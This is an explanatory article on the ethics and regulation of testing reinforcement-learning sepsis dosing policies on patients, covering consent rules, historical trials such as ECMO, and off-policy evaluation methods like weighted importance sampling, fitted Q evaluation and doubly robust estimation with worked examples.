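None of these rules mentions off-policy evaluation or sets a minimum estimated value for a policy. But a new learned policy has no animal studies and no earlier patients, so a sponsor would have very little to report without an evaluation on past records. The sponsor might argue that an evaluation nobody has run is not yet information, but it would have to disclose a bad result from one it had run.

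The rules also affect policies that continue to learn during a trial. The study plan must describe each expected change to the device, and most changes to the plan need FDA approval first. A sponsor may make smaller improvements in response to what the study reveals if it notifies the FDA within five working days, but these may not significantly change the device's design or basic principles. A research group that wanted to replace its policies with newly trained ones every few months would have to include that procedure in its original plan.

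For a device without significant risk, the sponsor normally needs only the review board's approval, the participants' consent and some record-keeping and monitoring.

### When patients cannot consent

Many patients with severe sepsis are too ill to consent to research. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, a doctor must then ask a legally authorized representative, usually a relative, for consent. Even if the representative agrees, the patient may take part only if the research is likely to help that patient personally or involves minimal risk and minimal burden, and an unchecked dosing policy meets neither condition.

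American law allows some emergency research with no consent at all. The FDA created this possibility in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), which describes it as a "narrow exception". It goes further than the ordinary waiver for federally regulated research, which covers only studies of minimal risk, as Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* explains. The conditions, as of August 2026, are in the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*:

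- The patients' lives are in danger, and the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
- Treatment has to begin before anyone can reach a representative, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand.
- Animal and other preclinical studies support the potential for a direct benefit to the individual patients.
- The risks are reasonable in light of what is known about the illness, the standard treatment and the new one.
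- The study would be impracticable without the exception.

The researchers must also consult the community, publish their plans beforehand, set up an independent committee to monitor the data, and keep trying to reach relatives. The FDA has to authorize the study in writing.

Septic shock easily meets the first condition. The second would exclude many patients, because treatment in intensive care continues for days and relatives are often at the bedside. The third condition matters most for learned policies. The evidence must concern a benefit to the people who receive the treatment, so a sponsor cannot rely on the chance that another policy in the trial will turn out well. The sponsor has no such evidence for one unchecked candidate among 96.

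### The rules in the European Union

European law has a similar structure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017; consolidated version of July 2026) governs medical devices. Its Article 62, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, requires that the expected benefits to participants or to public health justify the foreseeable risks, and that the sponsor keep checking that they do. A negative opinion from an ethics committee can stop the study. The device must already meet the general safety requirements, except for the features under investigation. For those features, the sponsor must take every precaution, including preclinical evaluation where appropriate.

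Article 68 in Advisera's *Clinical investigations in emergency situations* allows doctors to include a patient first and seek consent afterwards. The researchers must have scientific grounds to expect a direct and clinically relevant benefit for the patient. The study must pose no more than minimal risk compared with standard treatment, a condition absent from the American exception. A sponsor could hardly claim that a policy adds minimal risk without knowing how often, and in what direction, it departs from standard treatment.

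*Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), which governs drug trials in the EU, contains the same test of benefits against risks. Its chapter on *Protection of Subjects and Informed Consent* has a parallel provision for emergencies.

Some of this may change soon, because the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules in December 2025. The Parliament was due to vote on the proposal in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

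The EU's AI Act also covers medical devices that contain AI, but a provisional agreement in May 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in these products to August 2028, MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports. The EU published the final amending regulation on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For now, anyone who wants to test a sepsis policy in Europe mainly has to consider the device rules.

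### Usual care is often unproven too

One objection to the first premise is that current care also has little evidence behind it. This is largely true in sepsis, as the guideline panel's low ratings of the evidence and the FEAST trial show. The World Medical Association holds that research should continually test even well-proven treatments.

Weak evidence for usual care is a good argument for trials, but it does not make every alternative equally acceptable. Doctors know roughly how many patients die under usual care, and they adjust it when a patient gets worse.

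Experts also disagree only within limits. After the first hours of sepsis, the guidelines accept both liberal and restrictive fluids, so a policy that chose between the two would stay within the range of expert disagreement. A policy that gives neither fluid nor vasopressor to a patient in shock would fall outside that range, because neither side recommends it. To find out which kind of policy they have, researchers must at least run it on past patients' records and examine its recommendations. The objection therefore supports a trial of a policy whose recommendations have been examined.

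### Doctors can overrule the advice

In most proposals, a doctor sees the policy's recommendation and decides whether to follow it. This protects patients against obvious errors, and a sponsor could reasonably list it among the measures that minimize risk. It protects them much less against harmful advice that looks sensible, as tight blood sugar control did. Doctors may also come to trust a computer's suggestions too readily.

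Overruling the policy also reduces what researchers can learn about it from the trial. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, asks researchers to specify when doctors can override a policy and how they will analyze those cases. Suppose a policy would lower mortality from 30 to 25 percent if doctors always followed it, but they overrule it often enough to halve the benefit. By the usual sample-size formula, the trial would then need about 5,100 patients per arm instead of 1,250. With 96 arms, the total would be about half a million patients.

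The risks to each patient may be lower, but a trial is hard to justify if it exposes people to some risk and researchers learn almost nothing from it. A doctor's veto works better as extra protection for one screened policy, because the researchers already know its typical mistakes and can warn the doctors about them.

### Patients can agree to the risk

The philosopher Arthur Schafer argued that a patient's own values can justify a trial even when the doctor prefers one treatment, since it can seem paternalistic to refuse an adult who understands the danger and still wants to take part. Freedman replied that this confuses consent with competent medical practice. A patient may be free to insist on a treatment that the doctor thinks inferior, but a doctor who offers it as part of a study has already done something wrong. The World Medical Association likewise holds researchers responsible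 for protecting participants even after they have consented.

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody rejected this reply, arguing that equipoise wrongly applies the ethics of treatment to research, which has a different purpose. They held that researchers owe participants protection from exploitation and excessive risk, but not necessarily the best available care. According to *In the Literature* (2004), a review of the debate, Paul Miller and Charles Weijer responded that even an ethics centered on consent must recognize duties of care and broader social standards that limit what consent can justify.

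The dispute matters less here than it seems to, because those who reject equipoise still accept that researchers must minimize risk and that the value of the knowledge must justify the remaining risk. The third premise therefore holds even without the first. If researchers can rule out a dangerous policy by checking it against records, testing it on a volunteer adds unnecessary risk.

To write an honest consent form, researchers would also have to tell patients that the computer might recommend a harmful dose, and that nobody had checked the hospital's past records, which could have exposed some of the harmful policies. Some patients might still sign, but many patients in septic shock could not read the form.

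### Delay also costs lives

Sepsis kills millions of people a year, so delaying a better treatment by a month could lead to many deaths. The statistician Paul Meier suggested that most people would give up a modest expected benefit to help medicine learn something of value. Freedman doubted that enough patients, particularly very ill ones, would volunteer on those terms. The World Medical Association's Declaration does not allow the aims of research to take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants, and its principles apply even in public health emergencies.

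Even if one accepts the trade, it is not a reason to skip checking policies on past records. The check takes computing time and weeks or months of expert work, while a large trial takes years. If the check improves the choice of which policy to try, it may well save time overall.

If one in 20 candidate policies were better than current care, a research group that picked candidates at random and tested one per trial would need 20 trials on average to find a better one. If screening raised the proportion to one in five, the group would need five trials on average.

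The saving depends on whether evaluations on past records can separate good policies from bad. If they were no better than guessing, screening would cause delay without any benefit and could discard the best policy. The third premise is limited in the same way, since it requires researchers to remove only the risks that the data could reveal. It does not require proof of safety before a trial, because the trial would then be unnecessary.

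### The newborns and the heart-lung machine

A famous trial of the 1980s applied the first premise by changing each new patient's chance of getting each treatment as results came in. It tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen, removes carbon dioxide and pumps the blood back. This gives failing lungs time to heal, but it can cause dangerous bleeding. Robert Bartlett, a surgeon at the University of Michigan, had used ECMO on newborns since the 1970s and believed that it saved lives. A conventional trial would have given half the babies the treatment that his team thought was worse.

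The team instead used a method called randomized play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. A draw determines the next infant's treatment, and the ball goes back in. If the infant survives, the researchers add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, they add one for the other treatment. After n infants, the chance that the next one gets ECMO is

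$$P(\text{ECMO}) = \frac{1 + S_E + D_C}{2 + n}$$

where S<sub>E</sub> is the number who have survived on ECMO and D<sub>C</sub> the number who have died on conventional treatment.

The first infant was assigned to ECMO and survived. The second was assigned to conventional treatment and died. The third therefore had a 75 percent chance of ECMO, and by the tenth the chance had risen to 91 percent. Every infant after the second received ECMO and survived. In the results, published in 1985, all 11 infants on ECMO had survived and the one on conventional treatment had died.

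Critics objected that a comparison with a single conventionally treated infant proved very little. If the treatments were equally good and one of the 12 infants was going to die anyway, there was a 1 in 12 chance (about 8 percent) that it would be the one on conventional treatment. That is above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Other calculations gave very different answers, because each assignment depended on earlier results and statisticians disagreed about how to account for that.

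Bartlett's supporters could point to evidence from outside the trial. The team had enrolled infants who, judging by past patients, had at least an 80 percent chance of dying. If that figure was right, a run of 11 survivors was very unlikely to be luck. But critics doubted that past patients were a fair comparison.

Researchers at Harvard then ran a second trial, which assigned infants to the two treatments in roughly equal numbers until four had died in one group. Four of the ten infants on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. The next 20 infants all received ECMO, and one died.

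This trial drew the opposite criticism from some ethicists, who thought the Michigan results had already ended equipoise and the four infants should have had ECMO. The Harvard team had also asked only the parents of infants assigned to ECMO for consent, so the other parents did not know their children were in a trial.

A much larger British trial settled the question in 1996. Of 93 infants assigned to ECMO, 30 died (32 percent), compared with 54 of 92 assigned to conventional treatment (59 percent). About 24 more infants in the conventional group would have lived if that group had matched the ECMO group's death rate. The trial confirmed Bartlett's belief, but it also suggests that the critics were right to be wary of the 80 percent figure. The British infants and their care differed from those in Michigan, so their death rates are only roughly comparable.

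The Michigan trial was weakest on Freedman's second condition. Its design protected its own patients well, but its result did not convince enough doctors, so more infants went through later trials. Adaptive allocation always involves this trade-off to some degree, because the fewer patients a trial assigns to the treatment that seems worse, the less certain anyone can be that it is worse.

The ECMO case gives little support to trials of unchecked policies. Bartlett compared one new treatment, ECMO, with one old one, after about a decade of experience with ECMO had in effect screened it. If investigators instead assigned patients by drawing from an urn with a ball for each of 96 untested policies, they would begin by spreading patients almost evenly among the policies, and would learn which were bad mainly from deaths.

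### Algorithms that learn from people through their phones

Researchers let learning algorithms experiment on people when the stakes are low. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes health apps that use sensor and questionnaire data to decide whether to send a person a message. The algorithm adjusts its later decisions based on how the person responds.

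Much of this work builds on the *micro-randomized trial*, which randomly assigns each person a treatment at every decision, perhaps several times a day, rather than just once as in an ordinary trial. Researchers compare what people do shortly after receiving a message with what they do at similar moments without one.

HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, was tested in one of the first trials to randomize treatment repeatedly for each person. Predrag Klasnja, Susan Murphy and colleagues enrolled 44 adults for six weeks. Five times a day, the app randomized whether to suggest some activity, with a 60 percent chance of doing so, for up to 210 decisions per person. It sent nothing if it detected that the person was driving, and users could temporarily switch the suggestions off.

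Suggestions to walk raised the number of steps over the next 30 minutes by about 24 percent, or 59 steps. Suggestions to get up and move around briefly had no clear effect. At the start of the study, a suggestion of either kind raised the step count by 66 percent, but the effect faded as people seem to have got used to the messages.

That first trial used fixed probabilities, so the app did not learn. A later version did learn, in a 90-day study of people with mildly raised blood pressure. Its algorithm estimated when a suggestion would be useful to a particular person and adjusted the probability of sending one, always keeping some randomness. The developers had used data from the first trial to set the algorithm's starting assumptions and to test it in simulation. Susobhan Ghosh and colleagues later analyzed 91 users and warned that the algorithm's randomness can look like successful personalization.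 They also offered a way to tell the two apart.

Oralytics applied the same approach to toothbrushing. Anna Trella, Murphy and colleagues recruited 79 adults at risk of dental disease from clinics in Los Angeles and gave them electric toothbrushes that recorded how long and how well they brushed. For 70 days, an algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each person a prompt. It updated weekly using everyone's pooled data.

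The safeguards were fairly simple. The probability of a prompt always stayed between 20 and 80 percent, to keep anyone from receiving constant messages or none at all. The algorithm's reward penalized prompts likely to wear people out. If the learning system failed, the app could use a schedule prepared in advance. The team had compared several versions of the algorithm in a simulator built from earlier brushing data and did not redesign the chosen one during the trial.

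Trella and colleagues found signs that the Oralytics algorithm had learned, in some situations, whether a prompt would help. The trial did not establish whether Oralytics improves dental health, and the team planned a randomized controlled trial as the next phase. HeartSteps has a similar limit, since extra steps in half an hour do not show that heart health has improved. Zhao observes that such trials often reward short-term changes in behavior and do not settle whether health improves in the long term.

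### Why the same freedom does not extend to intensive care

Zhao argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence should be required before a trial. A badly timed prompt from an app is annoying, but the next one can be better. According to Gazi and colleagues, the worst likely outcome is that people stop responding or delete the app. That can ruin a study, but it leaves the person about as healthy as before. A wrong dose of vasopressor, however, can cause death or permanent organ damage.

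The phone trials also produce results quickly. The 79 people in Oralytics generated about 11,000 decisions, each followed within hours by a chance to brush. If one kind of prompt does not work, the algorithm can start using it less after a few weeks. If 79 sepsis patients entered a trial that measured survival at 90 days, the trial would produce only 79 outcomes, and an algorithm could not learn anything until some of the patients had died.

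Consent is also far easier. The participants in both phone trials were well enough to understand what they were joining, could take their time deciding, and could quit at any time. A patient in septic shock may be unconscious and cannot withdraw from a dose already given.

Whether a policy can be tried on patients depends more on the harm it could do than on whether it is used on a phone or in a hospital. An app that set insulin doses could kill someone overnight, so its developers would need strong evidence before trying it on patients. A program in intensive care that varied the timing of routine reminders to staff might be reasonable to test in a micro-randomized trial, if a late reminder could not hurt anyone.

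In the phone trials, the worst the developers had to fear was an ignored message or a deleted app. Even so, both teams used earlier data to choose a design for their algorithm and tested it in simulation before it sent anyone a prompt.

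## Estimating a policy's value from past records

Researchers studying policies that set drug doses usually have only past data to work with. According to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, 45 of 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026 relied solely on historical records, and only three tested their models in a trial on people.

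Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates J(π), the value of the candidate policy π, from the outcomes of patients treated under the doctors' behavior policy, π<sub>b</sub>.

### What has to be true of the records

Records can stand in for an experiment under three assumptions:

- *Consistency.* Patients received the treatment in the record, and the recorded outcome is the one that this treatment leads to. The assumption fails if a nurse never started the drip that a doctor ordered, or if one "dose level" lumps together doses with different effects.
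- *Overlap.* Doctors sometimes gave similar patients whatever the candidate policy would give them. In symbols, π<sub>b</sub>(a|s) > 0 wherever π(a|s) > 0.
- *No unrecorded confounding.* Among patients with the same recorded history, the doctors' choices did not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. The assumption fails if doctors gave more drugs to patients who looked worse in ways that nobody wrote down.

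If all three hold, differences in treatment among patients with the same history work much like random assignment in a trial. Researchers can roughly check overlap by counting how often doctors gave each treatment to each kind of patient. But Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistic can show whether the records include every confounder, so researchers have to ask clinicians what they look at when they choose a treatment.

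A hospital may also record a confounder that researchers discard when they simplify the data. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) works out which distinctions a simplified data set has to keep. For a single decision, researchers can safely merge two kinds of patients only if both have the same ratio π(a|h)/π<sub>b</sub>(a|h), where h is the patient's full history, for every treatment that matters to the evaluation.

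Suppose a candidate policy gives a vasopressor to everyone in a category that merges patients with low and very low blood pressure. If doctors treated half of each group, the ratio of the policy's treatment probability to the doctors' is 2 for both groups, and merging them does no harm. If doctors treated 20 percent of those with low pressure and 80 percent of those with very low pressure, the ratios are 5 and 1.25. The merged data no longer determine the policy's value, even if more patients are added.

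Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with HeartSteps, the walking app. A later version of the app used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. When they grouped the minute-by-minute step counts into five-minute blocks, they could not tell which side of the threshold a person was on at 6 to 7 percent of 6,590 moments. With 30-minute blocks, this rose to between 33 and 51 percent, depending on where the blocks began. Keeping the 40-minute total as well resolved every case. The four-hour blocks in sepsis research are much coarser, and they are too coarse if they hide something that doctors acted on.

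### Weighted importance sampling

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) keeps the recorded outcomes and changes how much each patient counts. A patient's weight is the probability of the recorded treatments under the candidate policy, divided by their probability under the doctors' policy:

$$\rho_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T_i-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The probability of a whole episode also depends on how the patient's body responds to each treatment. But the responses have the same probabilities under either policy once the state and treatment are fixed, so they cancel. WIS therefore needs no model of the illness. If G<sub>i</sub> is patient i's total discounted reward, the estimate is the weighted average

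$$\hat{J}_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

This example uses no discounting and has three invented patients, each with two decisions. The candidate policy always picks a single treatment, so the numerator of each ratio is 1 when the doctor gave that treatment and 0 otherwise.

| Patient | Treatments given | Doctors' probabilities | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Match the policy at both steps | 0.8 and 0.5 | 1 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5 | +1 (survived) |
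| B | Match the policy at both steps | 0.5 and 0.1 | 1 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 20 | −1 (died) |
| C | Depart from the policy | Not needed | 0 | Not used |

$$\hat{J}_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{2.5 \times (+1) + 20 \times (-1)}{2.5 + 20} \approx -0.78$$

Doctors would give a patient like B these two treatments only one time in 20, so B has to represent 20 such patients. The logic is sound, but it puts almost 90 percent of the weight on one person. The effective sample size measures how far the weights have shrunk the data:

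$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2} = \frac{22.5^2}{2.5^2 + 20^2} \approx 1.2$$

The three records carry about as much information as 1.2 equally weighted patients. B's outcome alone determines the result, and the estimate would have been +1 if B had survived.

Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. It is correct on average over many data sets, but in this example it would give −5.8 when the lowest possible value is −1. Gottesman and colleagues found that unweighted estimates for their sepsis policy fell outside the possible range of ±100 by many orders of magnitude. WIS estimates always stay within the possible range but have some bias in small samples.

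To use WIS, researchers have to estimate only the doctors' probabilities from the data. If the number of states is small, they count how often doctors chose each treatment in each state. Otherwise they train a classifier to predict the doctor's choice. Errors in these probabilities matter most for rare treatments. If the true probability of B's second treatment were 0.2 instead of 0.1, B's weight would be 10 and the estimate would be −0.6.

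### How long treatment uses up the data

If clinicians agree with the candidate policy half the time at each of ten decisions, the share of episodes that match throughout is

$$0.5^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

Suppose a policy is evaluated using only the past episodes in which clinicians made every decision as the policy would have, and half the remaining episodes match at each decision. After ten decisions, about ten of 10,000 episodes remain. If the true mortality were 30 percent, the mortality observed in ten patients would typically fall between 0 and 60 percent. With 18 decisions, the usual maximum in sepsis work, 2.6 million episodes would be needed to leave ten.

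The few remaining patients are also unusual. Gottesman and colleagues tested their learned policy on 3,855 patients but could use only 25 of them. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. In a shorter stay, doctors make fewer decisions that could differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the full treatment records of only 167 patients.

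Weighted estimates can favor an absurd policy. One estimator that Gottesman and colleagues tried gave its highest score to a policy of never using fluids or vasopressors. The only usable records came from patients doctors had left untreated, and those patients were less sick. Reweighting could have corrected for this only if doctors had also left some of the sickest patients untreated.

Larger data sets and newer methods have not removed the problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. One patient's weight reached 9.8 × 10<sup>14</sup>. A ratio of just under 7 at each of 18 decisions would produce a weight that large.

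| Study | Patients in the evaluation | Effective sample size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues, sepsis (patients with any weight) | 3,855 | 25 | 0.6% |
| A 2024 study of intensive-care admissions cited by Pei and colleagues | 2,531 | 3.3 | 0.1% |
| Pei and colleagues, sepsis | 500 | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, stroke | 44,894 | 93.6 | 0.2% |

The stroke study mentions 10 percent as a common threshold for a reliable estimate, and none of the four comes near it. In the evaluation by Pei and colleagues, one patient carried two thirds of the total weight. They also evaluated a network trained only to copy doctors, and its effective sample size was still just 2.5. At each decision, the network differed slightly from the model of doctors' behavior used to calculate the weights, and those differences multiplied over the episode.

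Researchers often limit extreme weights. Pei and colleagues kept every ratio between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47 percent of the ratios for their policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* describes combining a logarithmic transformation with the softmax function to keep the weights in long episodes within bounds. Such limits make the estimate more stable, but they also change what it measures. In the three-patient example, capping B's weight at 10 would move the estimate from −0.78 to −0.6 without any new information about the patients.

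Dutta, Liu and Tang point out in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that the effective sample size depends only on the weights and ignores how much outcomes vary. If nearly everyone survives whatever the treatment, a few patients may be enough for a good estimate. The effective sample size also does not describe the error of methods that do not use weights. A very low figure is still a reason to distrust WIS, and *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of research on heart pumps, asks researchers to report this figure with every value estimate.

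### Softened policies

A policy that always picks one treatment gives zero weight to every patient who departs from it even once. Researchers therefore often evaluate a softened version, which follows the recommendation with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other treatments at random. With 25 possible treatments:

$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon & \text{if } a \text{ is the recommended treatment} \\ \varepsilon/24 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

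Tang and Wiens give ε = 0.01 as a typical choice and consider the softened policy's value close enough to the original's in most cases. But such a small ε may do little for the effective sample size. In the ten-decision example, suppose that doctors who depart from the policy choose evenly among the other 24 treatments. The approximate results for 10,000 episodes are:

| ε | Effective sample size | Chance that the softened policy follows the original at all ten decisions |
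|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 12 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 71 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 1,070 | 6% |

With ε = 0.25 there is plenty of data, but the estimate is for a policy that nobody proposed.

Random softening also gives some weight to treatments that no doctor would choose. Pei and colleagues used a more careful version at a second hospital, in Beijing. They mixed the candidate policy with a model of the local doctors' behavior:

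$$\pi_{\text{mixed}}(a \mid s) = (1-\lambda)\,\pi_b(a \mid s) + \lambda\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

They chose the largest λ from a fixed list that passed several checks on a separate group of patients, and reduced it further in states where the two policies differed too much. One check required an effective sample size of at least ten, and another allowed no patient more than a tenth of the weight. The estimated advantage over the doctors was 0.058 on a scale from −1 to +1, too small to distinguish from zero. At the first hospital, without mixing, it had been 0.214. The second hospital had sicker patients and the policy there controlled only vasopressors, so mixing may not fully explain the drop.

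Gottesman and colleagues suggest designing policies that recommend several treatments, each with a level of confidence, and leaving the final choice to the doctor. More of the recorded patients will then have received a treatment the policy recommends, and researchers will be evaluating something closer to what doctors would use.

### A learned model of the patient

Researchers can also use the records to build a simulated patient and let the candidate policy treat it. They have to learn how a patient's state changes after each treatment and what reward follows. With a limited number of states, they can estimate the changes by counting:

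$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{\text{number of times treatment } a \text{ in state } s \text{ led to } s'}{\text{number of times doctors gave } a \text{ in } s}$$

Each simulation starts from a real patient's first recorded state. The policy picks a treatment, the model produces the next state, and these steps repeat until the episode ends or reaches a maximum length. The estimate is the average total reward over the simulated episodes. The recorded treatments don't have to match the policy's choices for a whole episode, so this method uses far more of the data than WIS does.

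The model's estimates are only as accurate as its simulated patient. If doctors never gave a treatment in some state, the formula divides zero by zero, and a neural network used instead has to extrapolate from other patients. Small errors can also build up. If the true risk of a fatal deterioration is 2 percent per decision but the model estimates 1 percent, it would predict 12 percent mortality over 13 decisions when the true figure is 23 percent.

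When a patient's state consists of many continuous measurements, developers often simplify the simulation by predicting only the average change in each one. This makes the simulated patient too regular. If a treatment raises blood pressure by 20 points in half the patients and lowers it by 20 in the other half, the average change is zero, and the model will simulate a stable patient even though half of the real ones are in danger.

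The bias can go in either direction. The model that Gottesman and colleagues fitted to sepsis records predicted better results than if every patient had survived. In experiments by Tang and Wiens on simulated sepsis patients, learned models estimated almost every policy's value to be near zero, which was too low for the good policies.

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* used a simple check that can catch some of these errors. It estimated mortality under the doctors' own policy and compared it with actual deaths among patients set aside for the check. A large gap would mean either that the doctors had changed their practice or that the states left out something important. Passing is encouraging, but the check tests the model mainly on treatments that doctors commonly gave, and the candidate policy may choose others.

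### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) skips the simulated patient and learns the value of each treatment directly. It estimates Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a), the total future reward if the patient in state s gets treatment a now and the candidate policy makes every later decision. FQE goes through the records repeatedly, and in round k + 1 it fits a network to the targets

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \hat{Q}_k(s', a')$$

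The rule resembles the one used to train many sepsis policies, except that the earlier rule assumed the next treatment would be the one with the highest estimate. FQE uses the treatment that the candidate policy would actually choose, so it does not seek out overestimates at every step. After enough rounds to cover a whole episode, the policy's estimated value is the average over the patients' first states:

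$$\hat{J}_{\text{FQE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_0^i)\,\hat{Q}(s_0^i, a)$$

An invented example with two decisions shows how values are calculated backward from the last decision, with survival counted as +1 and death as −1. Among patients who received the policy's treatment at the last decision, 60 percent of those in shock survived, a value of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and 90 percent of those who were stable survived, a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. If the policy's treatment at the earlier decision left half the patients in shock and half stable, the value of that earlier treatment is the average, +0.5.

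FQE can take its figures for the last decision and the earlier decision from different patients. In the ten-decision example, about 5,000 of the 10,000 episodes match the policy at any given decision, so FQE can use thousands of patients at each step, while WIS can use only ten in total.

Combining patients in this way is valid only if the state contains everything relevant about the past. Suppose the state leaves out earlier fluid, and patients who go into shock after a lot of fluid do worse than other patients in shock. FQE will then give both groups a value of +0.2 and overrate any policy that gives a lot of fluid early.

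Poor overlap is harder to notice with FQE than with WIS. If doctors never gave the recommended treatment, the network still produces a value, without the enormous weight that would reveal the problem in WIS. The policy may also have chosen that treatment because its value was overestimated from the same records, and FQE can easily repeat the error. This is why Tang and Wiens train policies on one part of the data and evaluate them on another. This helps with chance errors, but not with treatments missing from both parts.

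FQE can also be wrong about care that the data cover well. In the study by Pei and colleagues, 15.2 percent of the 500 test patients died, which gives the doctors' care a value of roughly 0.64 after discounting. FQE estimated it at 0.567. Such an error may partly cancel when researchers compare two policies, since FQE can underestimate every policy and still rank them correctly.

FQE also takes more computation than WIS. WIS needs only one model of the doctors' behavior for all candidate policies, but FQE trains a new series of networks for each one. With 20 rounds and 96 candidates, that is 1,920 networks.

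### The weighted doubly robust estimator

WIS can be unstable, and FQE can be steadily wrong. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combined weighting with predicted values in a method for sequences of decisions. Thomas and Brunskill developed a more stable, weighted version in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016):

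$$\hat{J}_{\text{WDR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \hat{V}(s_0^i) + \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \tilde{w}_t^i \left[ r_t^i + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}^i) - \hat{Q}(s_t^i, a_t^i) \right]$$

The first term is the average value predicted at the start of treatment, and the prediction may come from FQE or a learned model of the patient. The brackets contain the prediction error at each decision, which is the difference between what happened next and what the fitted values implied. The weight w̃ is the patient's importance weight up to that decision, divided by the sum of all patients' weights.

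Take the same three patients and suppose that the fitted values are 0.8 for A, −0.6 for B (who was very ill from the start) and 0.4 for C, with no change until the outcome is known. The average prediction is 0.2. A's survival beats the prediction by 0.2, and B's death falls short of it by 0.4:

$$\hat{J}_{\text{WDR}} = 0.2 + \frac{2.5 \times 0.2 + 20 \times (-0.4)}{22.5} \approx -0.13$$

B still has most of the weight, but the death was largely expected, so it moves the estimate much less than in WIS. C now also contributes, through the starting prediction. If the fitted value had been the same for all three patients, the estimate would again have been −0.78.

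The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it can get the right answer if either the fitted values or the weights are correct. If the fitted values are correct, the prediction errors average out to zero whatever the weights. The weighted errors measure how far off the predictions are, and so correct them, when the weights are correct. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) proves a version of this property, in which the estimate is unbiased if one of the two components is known and correct. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights, which brings back some bias in small samples.

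In medicine, both components usually contain errors. Thomas and Brunskill found that their new estimators often beat a learned model, frequently by orders of magnitude. Tang and Wiens, however, cite later experiments in which doubly robust methods were less accurate than the methods they combine. MAGIC, a compromise described in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), can use the weighted correction early in an episode and fitted values for the rest, where the weights are most extreme.

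The doubly robust estimate can also fall outside the range of possible values, because it adds a correction to a prediction. Pei and colleagues obtained −1.498 for a policy that chose treatments at random, on a scale whose lowest value is −1. The FQE estimate for the same policy was +0.395.

For their main sepsis policy, Pei and colleagues report a doubly robust value of 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the doctors. FQE gives 0.685 for the policy and 0.567 for the doctors. They consider agreement between the methods more informative than either result alone, and both methods give the new policy a higher value. But if episodes kept the same length, a value of 0.881 would mean that about 2 percent of patients died, and 0.685 would mean about 13 percent. The two estimates also aren't independent, because the doubly robust one starts from the FQE predictions.

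Other recent work shows a similar spread. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) reports values for a learned policy of 9.18 with WIS, 18.42 with FQE and 17.80 with the weighted doubly robust estimator. With each method, the policy's estimated value is 0.3 to 0.7 higher than the doctors', a much smaller difference than the one between WIS and the other two methods.

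*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* requires the doubly robust and FQE estimates to differ by no more than 0.02. They differed by 0.055 with the original reward, so the evaluation failed, and by 0.007 with a reward adjusted for confounding. Such a test can expose unstable estimates, but two methods that use the same flawed records can agree on a wrong answer.

Some researchers translate a policy's value into a death rate, which is easier to understand. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for tube feeding in intensive care and reported a "calibrated mortality" of 18.8 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for clinicians. Their reward includes laboratory results as well as survival, so they had to use past patients' outcomes to link estimated value to mortality. No patients were fed according to the policy, and the 18.8 percent is correct only if the estimated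 value is correct and the link still holds under the new policy.

### Confidence intervals and lower bounds

A single estimate does not show how much it might change with different patients, so many researchers use the *bootstrap* to estimate this. They draw patients at random from the data, putting each one back after the draw, until they have a new data set of the same size. They recompute the estimate, repeat the procedure hundreds of times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

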